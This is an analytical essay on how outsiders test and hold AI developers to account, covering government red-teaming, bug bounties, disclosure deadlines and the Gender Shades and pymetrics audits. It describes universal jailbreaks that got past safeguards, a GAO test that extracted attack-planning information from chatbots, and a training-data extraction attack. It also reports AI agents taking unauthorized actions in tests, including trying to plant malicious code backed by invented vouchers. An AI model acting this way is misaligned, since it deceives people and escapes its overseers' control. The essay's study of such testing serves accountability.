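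Anthropic patched some of the flaws that the testers found. But it says that after one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness "rather than simply patching this individual exploit". If the new design worked, this was safety learning, and the long contact between the testers and Anthropic probably helped, because a tester who understands a system can explain which assumption failed. Anthropic gives no figures on how much the new design improved on the old one.

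### The institutes' own accounts

The institutes published much less than the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it deep access, including to non-public tools and details, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same for CAISI, which is part of NIST. It credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but doesn't list any.

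OpenAI published the UK institute's most important judgment. According to OpenAI, the institute thought that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI probably didn't distort this view, since the institute recommended the post to its own readers. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, so readers can't tell from these accounts whether the testers found something that the companies decided not to fix.

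This arrangement follows from two jobs that the AI Security Institute has given itself. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said that outside evaluators independently check companies' claims and also act as a "constructive partner" to developers. These jobs can conflict, because someone checking a company's claims would want to publish as much as possible, while a partner may keep a flaw private to protect the public or to be invited back. The institute also said that the science was too young for its tests to certify a system as safe, so an invitation to test shouldn't count as a seal of approval.

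The institute has kept finding ways around OpenAI's safeguards. The Decoder reports that it found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's protections against cyberattacks. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, writes that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round before that model's launch, that OpenAI fixed the ones it heard about, and that the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones. These results concern cyberattacks, so they don't contradict the earlier progress on biological misuse. They do show the value of retesting, because one round and a fix could have given the impression that the problem was solved.

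### What a joint test leaves out

The UK institute looked for biological misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it. Anthropic likewise gave government testers its lists of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging answers, and said that this kept them from "searching blindly". This must have saved a lot of time, but if a company's policy leaves out a danger, the testers may leave it out too. Ren and colleagues' warning that familiarity makes testers predictable also applies to these testers, even though they don't work for the developers.

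Switching off account bans let the institute work without interruption, much as a leg-up does for a bank's testers, but it has a similar drawback. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would set off so many warnings while developing a jailbreak that the company would probably notice and ban the account. This is plausible, but the test could not confirm it because OpenAI had switched off the bans.

An AI company could check the prediction by copying the European banks. It would hire testers to use ordinary accounts, and would tell only a few managers about the test. After some weeks, the company would see which accounts its monitoring staff had banned and how far the testers had got with the rest. The testers and monitoring staff would then review together the warnings that nobody had acted on.

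The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a secret test in the spring of 2026. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how GAO investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging infrastructure. All four refused at first, but the investigators spent less than 12 hours on each chatbot and still obtained information from all of them that the GAO considered usable for planning an attack. A bomb squad commander helped check the results.

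The GAO used only two scenarios, so its exercise can't show how often the safeguards fail. It also tested for different harms than the UK institute did, so the results don't show that joint testing failed. But the GAO measured what a determined person can get when no one at the company is expecting them, which OpenAI's arrangement with the institute could not measure.

### When rivals test each other

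A developer can also avoid its own blind spots by letting a competitor choose the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, each running its internal safety evaluations on the other's models. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances*, a news digest, calls it the first joint safety evaluation between major AI companies. It quotes what must be Anthropic's conclusion, that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall", and adds that the tests found worrying behavior in some systems.

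Anthropic's statement that OpenAI's models behaved as well as its own is fairly convincing, because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by praising a competitor. A rival also has the expertise to run difficult tests, and it may have thought of problems that the developer hasn't. But each company knew the other was about to publish results too, which gave both a reason to be polite. Researchers at the two companies may also share assumptions that an outsider would question. The exercise was closer to peer review than to purple teaming, since its purpose was to compare and publish results rather than to fix a flaw together.

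### Testers who need an invitation

The largest difference between the bank and the AI company is that the bank can't refuse the test. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations without first giving it to the UK institute. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The previous model, Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to vouch for it.

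Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. An official said this was the policy for every new frontier model from an American company. Anthropic declined to comment, so its reasons aren't public. The episode could look like a company shutting out a tester that had embarrassed it, but the White House's request offers another explanation. Outsiders can't easily tell when a developer is being defensive, even if the timing looks suspicious.

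On October 12 the UK government announced that its institute would keep its pre-release access to models. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" about testing the latest models but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". When the institute's staff decide how harsh to be, they have no assurance that they will be able to test again, whereas a European bank that receives a harsh report must by law be tested again within about three years.

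## Bug bounties and disclosure deadlines

A government institute needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, but anyone can look for flaws in a released one. A bug bounty gives people who find flaws a reason to report them to the company. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a study of such programs, describes hackers as potential "enemies" of the organizations that pay them to look for weaknesses. With a disclosure deadline, the finder reports the flaw to the company privately and sets a date for publishing it.

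With both bug bounties and disclosure deadlines, the finder cooperates by telling the company about the flaw first. But the finder wants to be paid or to publish, and the company may not want to pay or have the flaw made public.

### When a hunt pays

People who search for flaws in return for rewards are known as hunters. If money is all that matters to a hunter, the work is worth starting when:

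*chance of a paid find × reward > cost of the effort*

Suppose a company offers $5,000 for each valid flaw. A bug hunter who thinks a week's work has a one in four chance of success can expect $1,250 on average. If she could earn $2,000 that week in another job, hunting pays less, though she may do it anyway because she enjoys it or wants a reputation. Her chance of being paid also depends on the company, which may decide that the flaw doesn't count, and on other hunters, since usually only the first to report a flaw gets the money.

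The company gains from a valid report when:

*loss avoided > reward + cost of sorting reports*

Staff have to read the bad reports to find the good ones. Suppose checking each report takes $300 of an engineer's time and the reward for a valid report is $5,000. If one report in 20 is valid, the company spends $6,000 on checking for each valid flaw, or $11,000 including the reward. If only one in 100 is valid, the total is $35,000. A company that avoids a $20,000 loss by fixing the flaw gains $9,000 in the first case and loses $15,000 in the second. It breaks even at one valid report in 50.

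Estimates of what bug bounties cost often leave out the work of sorting reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite an analysis of public programs that put the average cost at $85,000 a year for 156 distinct vulnerabilities, or about $545 each. That figure excludes platform subscriptions, program management and the time staff spent reading reports.

AI has made bad reports much cheaper to write. Suppose a plausible report written by a chatbot costs the sender $1 in time and fees and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid. If a valid report earns $5,000 and the company spends $300 checking each one, 1,000 reports cost the sender $1,000 and earn $5,000 on average, while the company spends $300,000 checking them.

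An engineer who has read 99 worthless reports has good reason to expect the hundredth to be worthless too, and may close it after the first paragraph. If that report describes a real flaw, the bug hunter who sent it will probably think the company is being defensive, when the engineer may just be short of time.

### curl closes its bounty

The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program that many other products rely on, started a bug bounty in April 2019. According to its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, only about one in 20 of the reports it received in 2025 described a genuine vulnerability. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the bounty would end on January 31 in an attempt to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

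TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes a notice from the curl project saying that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project still welcomed valid reports, but it threatened to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time, as quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A beginner who has found something odd and isn't sure it matters might well keep quiet after reading that.

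The developers weren't rejecting AI altogether. According to the same page, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

In the example with one valid report in 100, the reward is only a seventh of the cost. Abolishing it would save $5,000 per valid flaw but leave $30,000 of checking, unless the bad reports also stopped. It would be hard to tell from curl's experience whether they stop, because curl also moved its reports at the same time from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others, to the code-sharing site GitHub. Stenberg soon decided that the move was a mistake, and curl went back to receiving reports through HackerOne, as he explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

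A company can also run a private program, which admits only hunters it has invited. Public programs on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports, according to Sridhar and Ng. However, a private program excludes uninvited people who notice a problem. A pharmacist who sees a chatbot recommend taking methotrexate every day, for example, probably hasn't been invited.

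### What a higher reward buys

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public programs on HackerOne. Most programs received a burst of valid reports within weeks of opening and fewer after that. Programs with twice as many hunters found slightly more than twice as many flaws.

Individual hunters had good reason to switch programs. Within one program, the chance of a hunter reaching a *k*th valid find fell roughly as *k*^−1.85, while the total reward up to that point grew as *k*^1.40. Their product, the expected payoff, fell as *k*^−0.45, so at the tenth find it was about a third of its value at the first. For a hunter who worked across many programs, the expected payoff rose as *k*^0.19, and at the tenth find it was about one and a half times its value at the first. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each hunter finds the flaws that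 their particular skills and habits of thought reveal, and then does better in a new program.

Maillart and colleagues found that each new bug bounty program was associated with at least one fewer report that month at each existing program. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in a larger set of HackerOne data. They point out that companies may have opened programs because existing ones were receiving many reports. That would have made the loss to existing programs look smaller than it was, so it can't explain why Maillart and colleagues found one. The results more likely differ because Sridhar and Ng included private programs, which may keep a steadier group of hunters.

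Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10 percent higher reward brings only about 1 or 2 percent more valid reports. They concluded that hunters mostly want things other than money, such as experience, reputation or the satisfaction of helping. This finding suits HackerOne, where Ng worked, because it means companies with little money can still benefit from a bounty. The researchers had no reliable measure of how serious each flaw was, and thought they had probably underestimated the effect of money.

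In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Across all flaws, reports rose only about 2 percent for every 10 percent increase in the average reward paid. But valid reports about the most sensitive systems rose from one every three months to more than three a month.

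That works out to about six such flaws before the increase and 20 after it, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Google also announced a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, which may have attracted some of the reports. Still, two other Google programs whose published rewards stayed the same showed no significant change. Experienced hunters turned toward more serious flaws, and a small number of very productive newcomers joined them. The researchers were all affiliated with Google, but a company has little to gain from exaggerating how many serious flaws outsiders found in its products.

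Money may change what bug hunters look for more than how much they find. An AI company that pays only for attacks on its safeguards should expect hunters to focus on those, even if other flaws, such as wrong answers about drug doses, would hurt more people.

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, has argued that bugs are signs of larger flaws in how a company works, and that only large companies can afford to diagnose those flaws. Sridhar and Ng reasoned that if she is right, large companies should receive fewer reports as they fix the causes. They found that companies with more revenue received very slightly more. This is a weak test of whether companies learn from the reports, because large companies also tend to have more software to search, and the study couldn't measure how much of it each bounty program covered.

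Older programs received fewer reports. A program at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer a month than one at the 25th percentile, a big difference when the typical program received four. The products may have become safer, or the hunters may have found the easy flaws and left. As with the drug errors in Edmondson's hospital units, the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

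### Ninety days' notice

Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a flaw privately and publishing it later, but people disagree about who should choose the date. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. For more than a decade, its researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team gave every vendor a 90-day deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025).

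Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 before users had a patch. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, according to figures the team released in 2022.

These numbers lack a comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of reports from people who set no deadline, so part of its success may have come from delaying other fixes.

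*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) offers a better comparison. The researchers followed vulnerabilities over time and compared how quickly vendors patched them before and after they became public. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the vulnerability was public. However, vulnerabilities were not made public at random, and vendors may have hurried because attackers, as well as customers, could now read about the flaw. The study also measured only the speed of patching, and a fast patch can leave the cause of the flaw in place.

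Project Zero came to worry that its own push for speed may have led to vendors "papering over the cracks" without addressing root causes, according to TechRadar's *Google Project Zero changes rules on revealing cyberattacks*. In 2020 it decided to wait the full 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, even if the vendor released a patch on day 20. A vendor that finished early could use the remaining days to look for the root cause.

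Project Zero also helps vendors fix the flaws it finds. It often suggests a patch, checks the vendor's own, and proposes design changes that would prevent similar flaws. Several times, the vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability, and the two sides worked out a correct one together. This is close to purple teaming, even though Project Zero will publish with or without the vendor's agreement. The fixed date may help them work together, since they don't have to spend the 90 days arguing about when to publish.

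Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the vendor and product concerned within about a week of each report. Willis (2025), who introduced the change, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it leaves out the technical details. In early November 2026, for example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* showed that Apple had received reports about macOS on October 30, with a deadline of January 28. Willis mainly wanted to warn companies that build their products on other companies' software and need to pass fixes on to users, but the list also lets customers and journalists know the deadlines in advance.

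### Less time to fix more flaws

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that it would shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days after reporting a flaw, starting in February 2027, and to 30 days starting in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) gives AI as the reason in *Policy and Disclosure*. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers using the same kind of tools are more likely to find them too. Attackers can also study a patch and work out almost immediately what it repairs. Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it had been giving users to install a patch before it published the details.

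The large vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that an immediate change would leave users exposed while companies were still improving their repair processes. They also warned that an aggressive deadline might lead their engineers to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones that others had reported. And some companies that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages partly for these reasons.

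Vendors have an interest in asking for more time, but their objections to disclosure deadlines are plausible. A manager who will look bad in public for missing a deadline has a reason to move engineers to that flaw from a worse one that has no deadline. If everyone who reported a flaw set a deadline, this problem would shrink, but the engineers would have more deadlines than they could meet.

Google's Project Zero has also stopped making publication depend on whether a flaw has been fixed. It still tracks repairs, but agreeing with a vendor on whether one was complete often took several messages, and the team now has too many reports for that. It now changes the publication date only in two narrow cases. It publishes after seven days if criminals are already using the flaw, and it has granted exceptions for very widespread harm five times in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure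 Policy*.

A 30-day deadline suits a fault in a few lines of code better than one in a language model. Developers can block a particular question in a day, but retraining the model and checking that it hasn't become worse at something else may take much longer, and may not remove the flaw completely. A short deadline could therefore encourage them to block the question without retraining the model.

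### How a bounty can keep a flaw quiet

The company that receives a bounty report usually also writes the program's rules. Suppose a hunter reports that the company's chatbot wrongly tells patients to take methotrexate every day. The program covers stolen data but not wrong answers, so an employee closes the ticket as out of scope and the hunter gets nothing. If the terms also forbid her to publish her submission without permission, she can't warn patients either. At the end of the year, the company can truthfully announce that it resolved every valid report within a week, because it didn't count hers as valid.

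Scope rules keep engineers from being overwhelmed by complaints they can't act on, and a period of secrecy protects users while the engineers work on a fix. But once the company has decided not to fix a flaw, keeping it secret no longer gives engineers time to fix it. The program then mainly protects the company's reputation, even if everyone involved is honest and nobody intended that result.

If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It reasons that if the vendor doesn't think the flaw is a security problem, there is no reason to keep it secret. Project Zero's impression is that vendors have judged its reports much more carefully since it adopted this approach. This is plausible, because an employee who wrongly closes a ticket may now have to defend the decision in public.

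An AI company could put the same rule into its bounty terms, so that the hunter may publish once a report is closed. Publishing the methotrexate error would mostly help patients, but the rule would need an exception for some findings, such as a way to get instructions for a biological weapon.

### What AI companies pay for

The big AI developers separate flaws in their software from bad behavior by their models, and they have mostly paid for reports of software flaws. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. The program covers problems such as access to another user's data. When it opened, it excluded getting a model to say bad things, unless this also created a security problem. Participants had to keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorized them to disclose it, which the company aimed to do within 90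 days.

OpenAI has paid for some attacks on its models through separate programs. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get past its biological safeguards. It chose the participants, who had to sign an agreement covering everything they asked, received and found. In March 2026 it added a public bounty for safety problems that aren't ordinary security flaws, such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent. This bounty did not cover general jailbreaks.

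Anthropic's bug bounties have focused more on its models' safeguards. In August 2024 the company offered bounty hunters up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for attacks on a new version of its classifiers.

Google started a bounty for AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. It pays most for flaws that let an attacker make an AI product act against its user, for example by changing something in the user's account. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Google argued that a bounty is the wrong way to deal with content, and asked people to report it through the product. Google's general publication policy is more permissive than OpenAI's, since Google asks bounty hunters for reasonable advance notice, while OpenAI makes them wait for permission.

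Some of these exclusions are reasonable. A company can check whether an attacker read someone's email, but Microsoft's red team found that harmful answers are hard to reproduce and that it is hard to agree on which answers are harmful. If Google paid for every bad answer, it would soon be flooded with low-quality reports, as curl was, but on a much larger scale.

Even so, the methotrexate error would probably earn nothing from any of these programs, because the person who found it hadn't broken into anything or bypassed a safeguard. They asked an ordinary question and received a dangerous answer, which is how most patients would encounter the flaw. They could report it with a thumbs-down or a feedback form, but they would have no guarantee of a reward, a reply or a deadline.

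### The ChatGPT data leak

In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data*, 2023). They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, when the 90-day disclosure period ended.

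OpenAI changed ChatGPT and its terms of use only after the paper appeared. ChatGPT began to refuse the kind of request the researchers had used, and the new terms prohibited such requests.

This looks like a mixture of checkbox patching and defensiveness. Blocking the request was worth doing because it protects people from anyone who copies the published attack. But the researchers had warned that stopping one attack does not fix the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorized its training data and could be made to repeat it. Changing the terms does even less to fix this, because a thief will ignore them. It also means that a university researcher who wants to check the repair has to worry about losing an account.

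The timing suggests that publication prompted OpenAI to act when private notice had not. However, outsiders can't see what its engineers did during the 90 days. They may have been working on a more thorough fix, or may have considered the attack a low priority until it became public. Either way, publication greatly changed OpenAI's incentives, because until then only a few people could have used the attack.

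The researchers didn't need a bounty or OpenAI's permission to publish. If they had agreed to keep the finding confidential until OpenAI let them disclose it, the company would have had no deadline to meet.

### Permission to look

Safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Testers needed this protection before chatbots existed. In a HackerOne survey cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter of 1,698 top hunters on the platform had not disclosed a vulnerability they found, because the company had no policy for receiving reports and they feared legal trouble. HackerOne has an interest in this result because it sells programs for receiving such reports, but it is plausible that people keep quiet when they think they might be sued.

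A company's monitoring may also not distinguish AI testers from people who actually want dangerous help, because testers have to ask a chatbot for such help to find out whether it will give it. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether the generator reproduced images from films.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two commitments. The legal commitment is not to sue people who follow a company's rules for reporting flaws and take reasonable care to avoid harm. The technical commitment is not to suspend their accounts for the testing itself. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or another independent body vet people in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

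The technical commitment is harder to keep because automatic bans are part of the companies' defenses, and a promise to spare researchers is useful only if someone can identify them quickly. Vetting by universities would help academics more than a pharmacist with no interest in AI research who has found one alarming answer. Both could use an appeals process, but only after the company had banned them.

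The following year, Longpre and many of the same colleagues proposed a way to handle the reports themselves. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) calls for a standard report form, disclosure programs that cover a much wider range of flaws, and a coordination center that sends each report to every developer it may affect. Different companies' models often share a flaw. If one chatbot confuses daily and weekly drugs, others may too, and at present whoever found the flaw would have to contact each company under a different set of rules.

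A common form would also make it easier to sort good reports from bad ones. It could require the exact version of the model, the number of attempts and how often the failure occurred. An AI could invent those details, but a company can rerun the test and see whether it gets a similar rate. The center would still get floods of poor reports, as curl did, and somebody would have to pay its staff to read them.

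OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though it remained unclear exactly which activities this covered. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Customers that adopt it authorize good-faith testing and promise not to take legal action over it. Bug hunters still depend on each company's decision to join, and a promise not to sue them doesn't oblige the company to fix what they find.

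## Public audits and audits by agreement

Some researchers test a company's product without asking and publish the results under the company's name. Others first agree on terms with the company in exchange for access to its code and data. The best-documented examples of each date from 2017 to 2021, before today's frontier models. The public example tested programs that guessed gender from a person's face, and the example by agreement tested a program that ranked job applicants. Both tasks are much narrower than a chatbot's, which makes it easier to see what the companies did in response.

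### How Gender Shades worked

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Software developers could send a photograph of a person to each product, which would classify the person as a man or a woman.

Two datasets that researchers commonly used to test such products consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80 percent in one and 86 percent in the other), so a product could score well on them while often failing on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru made a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament, of whom 45 percent were women and 46 percent had darker skin. They also counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Averages for all women or all darker-skinned people would have hidden how badly the products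 did on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru ran the tests in May 2017. On December 19 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed, and on February 9, 2018 The New York Times published the story with the names. The audit was uninvited and public, but the companies had about seven weeks' private notice, much as they would under coordinated disclosure. Gebru was also not a complete outsider, since the paper lists her employer as Microsoft Research.

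Naming three competitors at once probably helped. If IBM improved its product, Microsoft would look worse by standing still.

### The retest

On August 21, 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies the first study had not named, Amazon and the smaller face-analysis company Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

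| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 8.7 |
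| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 6.6 |

All three named companies released new versions. IBM took 66 days from the private notice, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. IBM's new version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their much worse results in 2018 don't show that the other companies improved because they were named. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50 percent in 2017, it would have improved about as much as IBM and Microsoft did, without being named. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two extra companies at random. They picked Amazon after learning that police used its face recognition, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first study.

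Still, the audit very likely contributed. IBM and Microsoft mentioned it when they announced their updates, and all three companies improved most on the group it had singled out. The effects of the private notice, the newspaper story and the fear of falling behind a competitor can't be separated.

Companies' public statements were a poor guide to their actions. Face++ seemed the least responsive, at least in English-language sources, but its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most. The founder of Kairos wrote about the problem with evident concern, but the company's product still misclassified more than a fifth of those women.

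Gender Shades is also famous partly because it worked. *AI auditing* (2024) found that only some AI audit studies lead to the accountability they aim for, so the next public audit may not get similar results. Raji said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that anyone can look at a photograph and understand the error, but that it is much harder to get people upset about bias in a program that sets interest rates.

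### Amazon disputes the method

In January 2019, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, responded to the retest with *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. In it, the executive Matt Wood called the paper misleading and made several objections.

One objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong thing. Guessing someone's gender is facial analysis, while matching a face to a particular person, as police do, is facial recognition. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, defended this distinction and criticized journalists for ignoring it. The distinction is correct, and a high error rate on gender doesn't show how often the police would identify the wrong person. But Amazon also sold gender classification, which is what Raji and Buolamwini had measured.

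Wood also complained that the paper didn't state a confidence threshold. These products give a confidence score with each answer, and AWS told police to use only matches with at least 99 percent confidence. The threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. IBM reran the Gender Shades test itself and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17 percent that Raji and Buolamwini found, because IBM counted only answers with at least 99 percent confidence. Suppose a product reaches that confidence for 80 of 100 women and gets 3 of them wrong. Its error rate is then under 4 percent, however many of the other 20 it got wrong. That figure is fair only if customers discard answers below the threshold.

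AWS's last objection was that the researchers had tested an old version. AWS said it had improved the product in November, three months after the retest, and that its own test on 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups found no significant differences in how accurately it classified gender. The researchers could therefore have been right about the product in August even if AWS was right about it in January. But outsiders couldn't check AWS's claims from the post alone, and its test compared ethnic groups, which aren't the same as skin types.

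Amazon responded defensively, but it also ran new tests and offered to work with the researchers. AWS wrote that the researchers had not accepted its offers.

In June 2020, during the protests for racial justice in the United States, Amazon announced that it would bar police from using its face recognition for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until there was a federal law, and IBM left the market altogether. Amazon had fought the audit and the other two had acted on it, but all three now withheld the technology from police. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades for two years, but they had also organized shareholders and won local bans, and the protests put much more pressure on the companies than a paper could. The moratorium is therefore weak evidence that the audit changed Amazon's mind.

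### Did the improvement spread?

A company could have raised its score by tuning its product to the faces in the test, or very similar ones, without improving much on other faces. Raji and Buolamwini hadn't given anyone the photographs, but the original paper explained how to collect them. Reusing the photographs made the two years' results comparable, but only new ones could have ruled out such tuning.

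*Saving Face* (2020) reports tests, under way by October 2019, of products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. The tests covered gender, age, smiles, face detection and recognizing people by name. Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited on gender before, had notably larger gaps between groups on that task than the other two companies. This fits the idea that companies fix what an audit measures, although again there was no earlier test of Clarifai to compare with.

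In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition programs, including on whether they could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the program. The industry still had a serious problem with matching, a task Gender Shades hadn't covered. But NIST didn't compare results from before and after Gender Shades, so its study doesn't show whether the companies Gender Shades named had improved at matching too.

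Some changes went beyond the tested product. IBM published principles on trust and transparency, and Microsoft set up an ethics committee and invested in tools for detecting bias. IBM also tried to fix a harm to darker-skinned people by assembling a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. It did so without the consent of the people in the photographs, which created a privacy problem for all of them, including those with darker skin.

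### Testing without permission

Buolamwini and Gebru used the products as any developer could, which limited their legal risk. Researchers who go further may break a company's terms of service or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorized access to computers. The safe harbor proposals for AI testing are meant to remove researchers' fear of legal action.

Restricting researchers can also prevent a second test. If the companies had banned the auditors in February 2018, the public would have had only the companies' own figures, and IBM's figure was about a fifth of what the auditors measured. OpenAI's new terms of use after the ChatGPT data leak raised the same problem.

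### pymetrics opens its code

A company that invites auditors can show them things no customer would see. The start-up pymetrics sold a program that helped employers choose whom to interview. An employer's best staff, typically 50 to 100 people, played 12 short games based on psychological research. Applicants played the same games, and the program recommended those who played most like the staff.

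The company said every model it released met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on hiring discrimination. The rule requires the lowest pass rate of any group to be at least 80 percent of the highest. For example, if 50 percent of men pass, at least 40 percent of women must pass.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe an audit of this claim in the summer of 2020. A team from Northeastern University agreed with pymetrics to investigate five questions:

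- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or gender directly when scoring people?
- Could a dishonest employer get a biased model past the checks?
- Could a careless or malicious employee release one?
- Did the way the company cleaned its data undermine the results?

The auditors received the source code, internal manuals, records from seven client projects and the full data from one of them. They didn't tell pymetrics which tests they would run. The company paid before it saw any findings, through a grant to the university, so it couldn't make payment depend on a good result. It had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly. It could comment on drafts, but the auditors kept editorial control and could publish anything except the code, data and internal manuals. Wilson published the contract and budget in *Algorithm Audits*,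 along with a promise not to work for the company's competitors.

The program passed. The code applied the rule correctly and did not use race or gender to score people, and the auditors failed to trick it with false data from an imaginary employer. They found that some groups were missing game results more often than others, but how the gaps were filled made little difference to whether the model met the rule.

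The auditors also found that the software did not stop an employee from skipping the bias check and releasing a model anyway. An outsider playing the games could not have seen this. To prevent such releases, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the auditors considered that reasonable protection.

### What the auditors agreed not to ask

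The auditors had agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or to examine combinations of race and gender. They also didn't check whether the games predict job performance, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

Leaving out combinations of race and gender could hide large disparities. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the program passes 60 Black men, 30 Black women, 45 white men and 55 white women. Women pass 81 percent as often as men, and Black applicants pass 90 percent as often as white applicants, so the program meets the rule on both gender and race. But Black women pass only half as often as Black men. Gender Shades had found its worst errors by looking at this kind of combination.

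The company gave the auditors a reason for the limit. It said that it was interested in such combinations, but that regulators didn't recognize them, and that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might lead to a lawsuit. The company may well be right about this, but applicants could still lose out because of the limit.

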